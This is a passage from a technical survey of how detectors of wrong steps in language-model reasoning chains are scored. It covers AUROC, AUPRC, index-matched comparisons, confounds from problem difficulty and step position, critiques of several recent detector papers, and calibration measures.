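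Suppose we add four error-free chains of the same length to the pool. Each step number then has four more correct steps, so a high number is a weaker sign of error. AUROC falls to 150/220 = 0.68 with cumulative labels and to 49/88 = 0.56 with first-error-only labels. The detector hasn't changed, so a reader needs to know the mix of chains to tell whether a reported AUROC of 0.70 is better than counting steps.

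Comparing steps only with others from the same chain increases this advantage. In chain D the correct steps are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and the first error is numbered 4, so the detector ranks the error above all three correct steps. It also ranks every pair correctly in chains B and C, under either labelling, while chain A has no correct step to compare. The AUROC within each chain is therefore 1 wherever it is defined. This would happen on any dataset with these labels, because no correct step can follow the first error. It need not happen with premise-based labels, which can count a step after the first error as correct.

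### Comparing steps with the same number

A better control compares different chains at the same step number. For example, chain B has its first error at step 2, where chains C and D are still correct. A detector that reads the text should score step 2 higher in chain B than in the other two, while the step-number detector gives all three the same score.

To write this generally, let Tᵢ be the number of the first wrong step in chain i, with Tᵢ = ∞ if there is none, and let eᵢ(t) be the score of its step t. The index-matched AUROC at step t is

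AUC(t) = P(eᵢ(t) > eⱼ(t) | Tᵢ = t, Tⱼ > t) + ½ P(eᵢ(t) = eⱼ(t) | Tᵢ = t, Tⱼ > t)

where chain j must be long enough to have a step t. A single figure for the whole dataset is the average of AUC(t) over all step numbers, weighted by how many pairs each one supplies. In the four-chain example there are three pairs at step 1, two at step 2 and one at step 3. At step 4 no chain is still correct. All six pairs are ties, so the step-number detector gets 0.5. Any other score that depends only on the step number gets 0.5 as well, whether it rises, falls or peaks in the middle.

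These six pairs were also in the pooled calculation with first-error-only labels. The other 18 pairs compared steps with different numbers, and the detector ranked 14 of them (78%) correctly. Its pooled AUROC of 0.71 is above 0.5 only because of those 18 pairs.

The index-matched AUROC has an established counterpart in survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event such as death to occur. In *Survival model predictive accuracy and ROC curves*, Heagerty and Zheng (2005) proposed calculating a model's accuracy over risk sets. The risk set at time t contains the patients who have the event at t and those under study who have not yet had it. The index-matched AUROC has the same form as their measure if a chain is treated as a patient, its first error as the event and the step number as time. They also connected the time-specific values to an overall measure of how well the scores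 order patients by survival.

The two ways of labelling later steps have counterparts there too. Viallon and Latouche credit Heagerty and Zheng with the distinction between "incident" cases, who have the event exactly at time t, and "cumulative" cases, who have had it by then. Patients who are still event-free after t are called dynamic controls. *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* defines the incident/dynamic AUC as P(Mᵢ > Mⱼ | Tᵢ = t, Tⱼ > t), where M is the patient's risk score. This is the formula above without the credit for ties. *Survival prediction models* uses cumulative cases. For reasoning, that would mean comparing a correct step 4 with step 4 of every chain that had gone wrong by then. The step-number detector would still get 0.5, but a detector could do well by recognising the consequences of earlier errors, which is a good reason to prefer incident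 cases when the target is the first error.

Matching by step number requires enough chains with a first error at the same step, and there may be few such chains for late steps. It also controls only for step number. In data where annotators stopped at the first error, as in most of PRM800K, a rule that flags the last step of each chain would still score far above 0.5, because a chain with an error at step t ends there and most of the chains it is compared with continue. A detector that reads the whole chain could use its length in the same way.

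### AUPRC and its chance level

The recall of a detector is the share of wrong steps that it flags, which is the same as TPR. Its precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. If P(r) is the precision at recall r, then

AUPRC = ∫₀¹ P(r) dr

which is the form in *STEP* (2026), a study of methods for predicting whether a model's answer is correct. With a finite number of steps, researchers often calculate it as average precision. They lower the threshold one score at a time, multiply each increase in recall by the precision at that point, and add up the results.

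For the shop chain with error carried forward, the only wrong step has the third-highest score, 0.40. A threshold low enough to flag it also flags two correct steps, so the average precision is 1/3. AUROC for the same ranking was 0.6.

Constant scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of wrong steps, since the detector must flag everything to flag anything. Unlike the 0.5 of AUROC, this chance level changes with the data. The made-up chains have four different chance levels, and the average precision of the step-number detector is above all of them:

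| Labels and chains | Wrong steps | Chance AUPRC | Step number's AUPRC | Step number's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, four chains | 10 of 16 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| First-error-only, four chains | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Cumulative, with four error-free chains | 10 of 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| First-error-only, with four error-free chains | 4 of 26 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

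An AUPRC of 0.60 would be below chance in the first row and far above it in the last. Dividing AUPRC by the chance level doesn't make the rows comparable either, because a perfect detector's AUPRC of 1 is 1.6 times chance in the first row and 6.5 times chance in the last.

The dependence comes from precision. If π is the share of wrong steps and FPR the share of correct steps flagged, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

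A detector that flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones has a precision of 89% if half the steps are wrong, but 30% if one in twenty is. Changing only π, the share of steps that are wrong, doesn't affect how well the detector separates wrong steps from correct ones, so its AUROC stays the same. Changing the labelling rule changes both π and which steps count as wrong, which is why both columns change in the table above.

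AUROC and average precision can rank results in opposite orders. In Gulati and Wunder's study, Gemma 3's p(YES) on GSM8K has an AUROC of 0.848 and an average precision of 0.295, while Llama 3.1's on MATH has a lower AUROC, 0.696, but a higher average precision, 0.673. The orders differ because average precision depends on the share of answers that are wrong, which is 6.1% for Gemma 3 on GSM8K and 49.4% for Llama 3.1 on MATH. Those shares are also roughly the average precision expected by chance, so 0.295 is further above chance than 0.673.

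The graph-based detector of Zhao and colleagues gives a more extreme example, with steps as the unit. On their synthetic logic problems, it has an AUROC of 75.87 and an AUPRC of 0.97, both out of 100. Only 0.2% of the steps are wrong, so the chance level for AUPRC is 0.2, and the detector's score is about five times that. On GSM8K, the same method has a lower AUROC, 70.17, but a higher AUPRC, 14.3.

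AUPRC is still useful for comparing detectors on the same labelled steps. It gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the ranking, which is where a reviewer with little time would look. The probe that had a slightly lower AUROC but found more of Qwen2.5's errors at a 5% budget also had the higher average precision, 0.538 against 0.419. A published AUPRC should come with the share of wrong steps and the choice of positive class. *STEP* reports AUPRC with each class as positive. If correct steps are the positive class, the chance level is 1 − π, so when errors are rare, even a detector that ranks steps at random has an AUPRC close to 1.

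### When difficulty passes for a signal about the reasoning

A detector can raise its pooled score without checking any steps, by using the position of each step or the difficulty of the problem. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a detector that recognises hard problems can rank wrong steps above correct ones without finding any errors.

The clearest studies of this concern whole attempts at a problem instead of steps. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the pairs behind a pooled AUROC into those from the same problem and those from different problems:

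AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A score based only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so all within-problem pairs are ties and the within-problem AUROC is 0.5. If a dataset has one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so the pooled AUROC alone cannot show that a detector has learned anything from the attempt.

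*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose every attempt at the easier task gets a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one gets 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes gives 100 pairs. The score ranks 81 pairs correctly, ranks 1 incorrectly and ties on 18, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90, counting each tie as half. The 18 ties are all the pairs in which both attempts are at the same task, so λ is 0.18 and the AUROC within each task is 0.5.

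λ shrinks quickly as tasks are added, because within-task pairs grow in proportion to the number of tasks while total pairs grow with its square. Repeating the same pattern over 500 tasks gives 4,500 within-task pairs out of 6.25 million, or 0.07%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report about the same share for a real dataset with 500 tasks and ten attempts per task. Across the datasets they analysed, more than 99.93% of pairs were between different tasks or different models. A score based only on how often each model failed each task reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Detectors that observed the early part of a run mostly had within-task AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

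Between-problem pairs also dominate in studies of reasoning. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four uncertainty scores on five models, using competition mathematics and science questions. In one comparison, 99.05% of the pairs were between questions. The score used there, based on the gap between the model's most probable next word and a less probable one, had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, so it barely reflected the weaker result. For all 20 combinations of model and score, certainty was better at identifying questions that the model tended to get right than at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

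Bulut's main test examined a published claim that a probe can predict whether a model's answer will be right from the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of its reasoning. Using a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each, Bulut reconstructed the probe and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Bulut then tested how well the same probe ranked attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the sixteenth token, which suggests that the probe was relying on information about the question that faded as the model wrote.

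Problem difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Bulut took 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems and scored each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score uses neither the question nor the reasoning, and for 92% of the problems it is based on a single other attempt. Its pooled AUROC was still 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published studies of probes.

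These results don't rule out that internal states contain information about an attempt. In a follow-up analysis, Bulut removed each problem's average from the hidden states before training, and the probe's within-problem AUROC rose to 0.556 at the 32nd token. Much of the signal came from three problems, and in two of them the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. Bulut tested only early tokens, at most the first 512, in one model of 7 billion parameters. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that information about whether an answer is correct is more concentrated near the end of a response, which a probe like Bulut's would not have covered.

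The results in the table above use one answer per problem, so λ is zero and the AUROCs of Gulati and Wunder's probe, up to 0.914, could reflect difficulty, correctness or both. Part of p(YES)'s lead over the plain verdict could also come from ranking the problems more finely.

Combining datasets creates the same effect on a larger scale. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled figures for the four parts of its benchmark but does not use them as its main results, because a score can look good just by being higher on the easier parts. ProcessBench has the same problem because errors are more common in its harder datasets. Based on the benchmark's counts, a detector that gives every chain the error rate of the chain's dataset would have an AUROC of 0.60 for predicting whether a chain contains an error.

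### Controlling for position and difficulty together

For steps, the two shortcuts require opposite comparisons. If the eight made-up chains, four with errors and four without, each answer a different problem, a second "detector" could score every step 1 on the four problems that the model got wrong and 0 on the other four. It would have no information about where an error is.

| What the detector outputs | Pooled, cumulative | Pooled, first-error-only | Within chains | Index-matched |
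|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step number | 0.68 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

Comparing steps within a chain removes the effect of problem difficulty but makes the step number a perfect predictor. Matching steps by number across chains removes that predictor but leaves the effect of difficulty. Pooling allows both shortcuts, and most of its comparisons are between steps from different problems. With first-error-only labels and 1,000 chains that each contain an error, only about one pair in 1,000 has both steps in the same chain.

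Holding both the problem and the step number fixed requires several chains for the same problem. At each step number, the comparison is between chains that have their first error there and other attempts at that problem that are still correct. Both detectors in the table would then get 0.5. This needs a lot of data. Bulut had 256 attempts per problem, but the within-problem analysis used only 22 of the 128 problems. Dividing those attempts further by the position of the first error would leave many comparisons with very few pairs.

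For benchmarks with one chain per problem, Bulut recommends measuring how much a detector adds to a baseline that uses only the question. In a test planned in advance, a baseline built from the difficulty level, the topic, the model's identity and simple text statistics had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.85, but with 33 test runs, the confidence interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167. For first-error detection, the baseline would also need the step number.

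## Detector comparisons on step-level scores

Papers that introduce a new detector usually include a table in which it has the highest AUROC. To judge whether it achieved this by checking the reasoning, readers need to know details outside the table, such as how the researchers treated the steps after the first error and whether a detector could use a step's position in the chain.

### Scoring a step from the model's own computation

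Zhao and colleagues score a step by how the model computed it. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each of its layers contains an MLP, a component that does much of the processing but is hard to interpret. For each MLP, they trained a replacement called a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output with at most 128 of its 131,072 features active per token. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as multiplication.

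At the last token of each step, the researchers traced the model's next prediction back to the features and input tokens that influenced it most. This gives an attribution graph whose nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and whose edges show how strongly one node influences another. They kept the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence and summarised the graph as a fixed list of numbers, including node counts, activation strengths, connection density and the shortest path from input to output. A gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, computed an error score from these numbers.

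The data came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. For the two synthetic datasets, a larger Llama model judged each step and a program checked whether the expression still had its original value. The researchers kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the model alone. They discarded all steps after the first error.

| Dataset | Wrong steps | AUROC (graph / best baseline) | AUPRC (graph / best baseline) | FPR@95 (graph / best baseline) |
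|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 / 0.588 | 0.010 / 0.004 | 79.2% / 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 / 0.765 | 0.289 / 0.056 | 37.1% / 63.3% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 / 0.626 | 0.143 / 0.108 | 79.6% / 86.3% |

FPR@95, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of correct steps that a detector flags when its threshold is just low enough to flag at least 95% of the wrong steps. Lower is better, and random scores give about 95%. Among 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 are wrong. To catch 95% of such errors, the graph method also flags about 366 correct steps. On GSM8K, at the same recall, it flags about 744 of the 934 correct steps in every 1,000, so a reviewer still has to reread most of the steps.

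FPR@95 depends heavily on the wrong steps that are hardest to find. When the researchers replaced gradient boosting with a random forest on the Boolean data, AUPRC rose from 0.010 to 0.045, but FPR@95 went to 100%. More than 5% of the wrong steps apparently shared the lowest score, so catching 95% of them meant flagging every step.

Mislabelled steps raise FPR@95 for the same reason, and the GSM8K labels probably contain many. Llama solved 75.82% of the 1,319 test problems, which leaves 319 chains with a wrong answer. The judge labelled 6.6% of the 8,737 steps as wrong, and a truncated chain has at most one wrong step, so about 577 chains have an error label. At least 258 of the 1,000 chains with a right answer, about a quarter, must therefore have one. ProcessBench's human annotators found errors in 3.5% of such chains on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues compared the judge with human labels but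 reported figures only for the synthetic data, where the two agreed on 84.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

The baselines were mostly weak. The two trained probes had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. On the Boolean data and GSM8K, they did best when using the model's embedding layer, where a token's vector does not yet depend on its context. The graph method beat these probes, but that is little evidence of how it compares with a good one.

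In another experiment, the researchers built the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being scored. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.703 this way and 0.702 with the finished step, so including the step did not improve the score. The GSM8K score may reflect signs that the model was about to make a mistake, or only that the problem was hard or the chain was long. On arithmetic, waiting for the finished step raised AUROC from 0.860 to 0.925 and AUPRC from 0.121 to 0.289, so the step's computation does contain useful information there.

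The classifier could also have used length. One of its inputs, the total number of active features, is among five that the paper shows to be highly predictive on GSM8K. Each token activates up to 128 features per layer, so if this total covers all the text so far, it closely tracks the number of tokens. The paper has no baseline that uses step number or length. It compares detectors separately on arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and the graph method leads in each group. This removes some of the effect of difficulty, but each group still mixes early and late steps.

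The detector transferred poorly. After training on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.616 on Boolean expressions and 0.570 on GSM8K. After training on Boolean expressions, its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.444, slightly worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks produce different signs of error. But a classifier that relied on length could fail in the same way, because a length that is high for one dataset may be ordinary for another.

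Two worked examples give more direct evidence that the graphs can reveal an error. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other example, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature. These cases suggest that the method can sometimes find a cause of an error, but two selected examples aren't enough to estimate how often.

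### A teacher that needs the labels

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look at how hidden states change between steps. They average the hidden states of each step's tokens into one vector, so a reasoning chain becomes a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. They expect correct reasoning to move smoothly and the first error to appear as a jump.

They trained two detectors with cumulative labels. The "teacher" centres each chain on the average of its correct steps and divides by their spread. It then uses contrastive PCA to project the vectors onto 16 directions chosen to separate first errors from correct steps. A small neural network scores each step from the position, speed and changes of direction of the projected path. The teacher needs the correct labels even for test chains, so it can't be used on a new, unlabelled chain. The "student" needs only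 the hidden states to score a chain. It is a BiLSTM, a network that processes the whole chain forwards and backwards. They trained it on the step labels and the teacher's scores.

Alvarez and Baheri call the teacher a diagnostic upper bound on the signal in hidden states. However, the teacher cannot establish that hidden states contain this much signal, because the labels alone can separate the steps. In the shop chain, only step 0 is correct under cumulative labels, so step 0 is the centre and its distance from the centre is zero. The other five steps are all farther away, whatever they contain.

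The effect shrinks as the number of correct steps grows, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose the vectors are pure noise, with *d* independent coordinates of variance *s*². A correct step helps determine the centre, so with *n* correct steps its expected squared distance from the centre is *ds*²(1 − 1/*n*), compared with *ds*²(1 + 1/*n*) for a wrong step. The expected squared distance is therefore three times as large for wrong steps when there are two correct steps, and 1.5 times as large when there are five. Real chains may add to the effect by drifting away from their opening steps even when every step is right. One test would be to treat the second half of a flawless chain as wrong and check whether the teacher still separated the two halves, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

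The student should also be compared with a step-number baseline, because step number alone reached an AUROC of 0.83 with cumulative labels in the earlier made-up example. The paper has no step-number or length baseline, so it is unclear how much the student's AUROC of 0.750 on ProcessBench improves on what step number alone would achieve.

| Detector on ProcessBench | Step AUROC | First-error accuracy |
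|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.910 | 68.7% |
| Student | 0.750 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 24.4% |
| LLM-Check (attention patterns) | 0.619 | 43.8% |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 46.3% |
| Perplexity | 0.512 | 43.2% |

Apart from the teacher, the two detectors with the highest AUROC have the lowest first-error accuracy. A score that rises steadily along a chain would produce this pattern, because it does well under cumulative labels but crosses a threshold at a point that depends little on where the error is. If first-error accuracy includes error-free chains, as the paper's definition suggests, always answering "no error" would score about 35%, and the student would do no better.

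The student's AUROC of 0.998 on PRM800K, higher than the teacher's 0.985, also calls for caution. PRM800K's labellers usually stopped at the first error, so a chain that ends without a final answer probably ends in a wrong step. The student processes the chain in both directions and could use this pattern to identify the wrong step without checking the mathematics.

The paper also proves a theorem about when the first-crossing rule finds the first error. Let *m* be the typical score of a correct step and γ the margin by which a first error stands out. The theorem makes three assumptions:

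- With probability at least 1 − β, the first error scores at least *m* + γ.
- With probability at least 1 − α, every estimated score up to the first error is within γ/4 of its true value.
- The probability that a correct step's true score reaches *m* + γ/4 is at most *q*, which shrinks exponentially as γ grows.

If the threshold is *m* + γ/2 and the first error is at step *T*, counting from 1, then

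P(the rule names step *T*) ≥ 1 − α − β − (*T* − 1)*q*

The estimated score of the first error is at least *m* + 3γ/4, so it crosses the threshold. An earlier step can cross only if its true score is at least *m* + γ/4, which could happen at any of the *T* − 1 earlier steps. With α = β = 0.05 and *q* = 0.02, the guarantee is 82% for an error at step 5 and 52% for one at step 20. The guarantee doesn't depend on later steps, so the path may return to normal after the error.

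The proof depends mainly on the margin assumption. Given these assumptions, it would apply equally to scores from a judge, because it uses no property of hidden states. Alvarez and Baheri accept that if an error leaves hidden states looking like those of correct reasoning, no detector of this kind is sure to find it. As evidence for a margin, they report that 83.9% of first errors lie more than one standard deviation from the correct steps in the projected space. But the projection uses the labels, and many correct steps may also lie that far out, while the theorem requires a first error to stand out from nearly every correct step before it.

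When the researchers trained on hidden states from one language model and tested on another's, the student's AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59, while the teacher's stayed above 0.90. They attribute the difference to a general signal that the teacher captures and the student misses. However, the teacher received the correct labels for the new model's chains, and centring on correct steps would help with any model. The teacher was less stable across datasets. When ProcessBench was left out of training, the teacher's AUROC on it was 0.592, below the student's 0.625.

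### Scoring a step by its agreement with correct solutions

Researchers often have access only to the text a commercial model produces. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* relies on the tendency of correct solutions to the same problem to share intermediate results. The paper samples 20 chains per problem and uses the known answers to select the correct ones. Its simpler method, NIBS, compares a step with every step in each correct chain, takes the highest or mean similarity within that chain, and averages the results over the correct chains. It measures similarity either by comparing sentence vectors or by using a separate model to check whether one statement implies the other.

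The second method, GIBS, represents a chain as a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them. It finds the largest part that the graph has in common with each correct solution, then trains a small network to predict which steps belong to these shared parts. The trained network can score a new chain without being given the answer. In the shop problem, correct solutions contain 45 pencils, so the step with 35 and the later steps that use this wrong number should get low scores.

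GPT-4o labeled the steps after seeing the right answer to each problem. Across three datasets and three models, GIBS had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.81 and came first in seven of nine comparisons. The researchers ran a separate test on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, using labels that marked only the first error. The table shows AUROC on all steps, then in the first-error test.

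| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIBS | 0.647 → 0.616 | 0.808 → 0.789 | 0.662 → 0.684 |
| NIBS, highest implication | 0.494 → 0.538 | 0.666 → 0.711 | 0.580 → 0.663 |
| Token entropy | 0.551 → 0.557 | 0.610 → 0.600 | 0.601 → 0.684 |
| P(true), the model's own verdict | 0.523 → 0.513 | 0.518 → 0.515 | 0.509 → 0.509 |
| NIBS, highest vector similarity | 0.384 → 0.428 | 0.339 → 0.453 | 0.345 → 0.477 |
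| Sequence likelihood | 0.401 → 0.494 | 0.246 → 0.301 | 0.320 → 0.472 |
| LeCo, also based on likelihood | 0.328 → 0.384 | 0.312 → 0.331 | 0.276 → 0.388 |

GIBS's results changed little, so they don't depend mainly on the consequences of earlier errors. But its lead over entropy on Phi-4-reasoning was only 0.0004 in the first-error test, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

Several baselines had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they ranked steps in the wrong direction. Their scores were still informative, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70. On all of Phi-4-reasoning's steps, LeCo reversed would reach 0.724, above GIBS's 0.662. Position may be the reason. If a model's words become easier to predict as a chain goes on, likelihood will be highest at the end, where errors are also more common. Dropping the steps after the first error should then bring the AUROCs closer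 to 0.5, as it did for all three scores in the bottom rows on all three models. A step-number baseline could test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one, or a baseline for length. The paper also doesn't establish whether GIBS uses position, which a dependency graph partly reveals.

The researchers came closer to measuring location by taking one incorrect chain for each of 50 MoreHopQA questions per model and checking whether the step with the lowest GIBS confidence was the one that people identified as wrong. The two steps matched in 30 of the 50 chains from Phi-4-reasoning (60%) and 40 of the 50 from DeepSeek (80%). Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 46% to 72% and 67% to 89%. The test included only chains known to be wrong, so it could not measure how often GIBS raises a false alarm on a correct one.

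Scores based on agreement with known solutions depend on how reliable those solutions are. When the researchers used the majority answer instead of the known one, AUROC on MoreHopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama, whose majority-selected chains overlapped with the correct ones only about 28% of the time. For Phi-4-reasoning, which had an overlap of about 80%, AUROC hardly changed.

### Predicting failure without locating it

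Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict that its answer will be wrong. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the hidden state at the end of each reasoning chain for 100 MATH problems. They labeled each chain only by whether its final answer was wrong, so the data don't show which step failed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 other problems, compared with 0.674 from asking the model how confident it was.

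In a test on 89 chains, the hidden state of the first step alone gave an AUROC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840), and the full chain gave 0.800. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden state at the first step already indicates whether its reasoning will succeed.

Even if that is right, the probe hasn't located an error. Suppose it gives every step of the shop chain a score of 0.8 and every step of a chain that ends correctly a score of 0.1. These scores predict both outcomes perfectly. But with a threshold of 0.5, the first-crossing rule picks step 0 in the shop chain and in every other failing chain scored this way, so it is right only when the first step is wrong. To locate an error, a score has to be low on the correct steps and rise at the first wrong one. A score that is high from the start can help a user decide whether to discard the chain, but it can't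 be used to find the step that needs fixing.

The average scores over time don't establish whether the score detects errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between failing and successful chains was largest at the first step, at 0.41. For Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 along the chain. An error detector might produce a growing gap, but the averages combine chains whose first errors occur in different places. Aligning the chains at their first error would show whether the score jumps there, but the researchers would have needed step labels to do this.

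The first-step probe may also be responding to the problem, because the hidden state it reads reflects the question as well as the opening step. The study has no probe trained on the question alone, but a control with several chains per problem suggests that problem difficulty affects the scores a great deal. Among the 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the average probe score was 0.481 for failures and 0.278 for successes, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the pooled 0.953. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 under the same assumption.

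The researchers also used the probe to choose among 12 chains for the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 62% with the probe's choice, 56% with a random choice and 75% with a majority vote. At least one chain was right for 88% of problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's choice was slightly worse than random. The paper presents these results as evidence that the error signal is diagnostic but cannot be used to improve reasoning. But choosing a chain only requires ranking chains for the same problem, so the results also suggest that the probe is better at recognising hard problems than faulty chains.

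Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies in the first step to test whether the signal was visible in the text. Its AUROC was 0.590, compared with 0.787 for the hidden-state probe. First steps from failing and successful chains did not differ significantly in length (p = 0.211) or in how many numbers they contained (p = 0.726). First-step length is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's result. The four studies include no other length comparison.

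The comparison doesn't show that the text conceals the error. Word frequencies can't be used to tell whether a calculation is right, and a judge reading the same step might do much better. In the paper's own example of a concealed error, the model is asked for a weekly amount of milk and multiplies the daily amount by 30, a mistake that any careful reader would see. The two AUROCs also may not come from the same chains, since the paper gives a sample of 200 for the text comparison and 89 for the first-step probe.

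Length could still affect the result for complete chains. The researchers limited outputs to 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the experiment, and a chain that reached the limit before giving an answer would presumably count as wrong. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet its probe had the highest AUROC, 0.977 in cross-validation. Unfinished chains would explain both figures, because a probe at the last token could easily distinguish a final answer from an unfinished sentence.

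### Similar AUROCs for different tasks

The graph method's AUROC on GSM8K, the transport student's AUROC on ProcessBench, GIBS's best first-error result and the first-step probe's result all lie between 0.70 and 0.79, but they cannot be ranked against one another.

| Detector | AUROC | What the score has to predict | Steps after the first error | Control for step number or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
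| Attribution graph | 0.702 | Wrong step, according to a judge | Dropped | None |
| Transport student | 0.750 | Any step from the first error on | Counted as wrong | None |
| GIBS | 0.789 | First wrong step, according to GPT-4o | Dropped | None |
| First-step probe | 0.787 | Wrong final answer | Not labelled | Length of first step compared |

Detectors can be compared more fairly within a study than across studies because they all rank the same steps, so neither the mix of chains nor the labelling rule can by itself favour one of them. A large enough lead therefore shows that one detector has information that another lacks, but that information might be the number of tokens so far. The graph method's lead of 0.16 on arithmetic would be strong evidence about reasoning if a step-number rule scored close to 0.5 on those steps, but much weaker evidence if the rule scored 0.85. Comparing only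 steps with the same number, as in the index-matched AUROC, would remove the advantage of using step position, but none of the four studies does this.

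## Calibration of step scores and the choice of threshold

A detector is calibrated if about 30% of the steps it scores near 0.3 are wrong, and likewise for every other score. A detector can have a high AUROC without being calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores are calibrated, a user can set a threshold knowing only how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong step is four times as bad as flagging a correct one. Flagging a step with error probability p then has an expected loss of 1 − p and accepting it has an expected loss of 4p, so flagging is better whenever p is above 0.2.

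### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the steps into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its steps that are wrong. If bin j contains nⱼ of the N steps, with average score pⱼ and wrong share wⱼ, then

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) · |pⱼ − wⱼ|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each step's score pᵢ and its label yᵢ, which is 1 for a wrong step and 0 for a correct one:

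Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a detector scores ten steps. It gives 0.1 to four steps, all correct; 0.4 to another four, one of them wrong; and 0.9 to the last two, one of them wrong. The gaps between the score and the share of wrong steps are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, so ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.18. The squared differences add up to 0.04, 0.84 and 0.82 in the three groups, so the Brier score is 1.70/10 = 0.17.

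| Scores for the three groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 (original) | 0.18 | 0.170 | 0.81 |
| 0.01, 0.16, 0.81 (squared) | 0.10 | 0.148 | 0.81 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 (observed wrong shares) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 for every step | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |

Squaring the scores lowers ECE but doesn't change AUROC, because the steps stay in the same order. Replacing each score with the share of steps at that score that are wrong also keeps the order, and it brings ECE to zero. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves AUROC unchanged. It also leaves the first-crossing rule's answers unchanged if the user transforms the threshold in the same way. When the scores are squared, for example, a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.09.

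The last row shows why a low ECE is not enough. Giving every step the overall error rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Its Brier score is worse than the third row's because the Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate wrong steps from correct ones. The original detector has a Brier score of 0.170, of which 0.045 comes from gaps between the scores and the actual share of wrong steps in each group. Rescaling can remove that part. The other 0.125 remains because two of the groups contain both wrong and correct steps.

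### Calibrating a judge on ProcessBench

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report the same pattern on real chains in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI. They give it a solution up to step k, ask whether step k is correct, and read off a probability without having the model write anything. They calibrate these probabilities on 100 labelled solutions and test them on a separate half of ProcessBench, averaging over 20 random splits. One baseline uses the ordinary next-word probabilities of the judge's base model.

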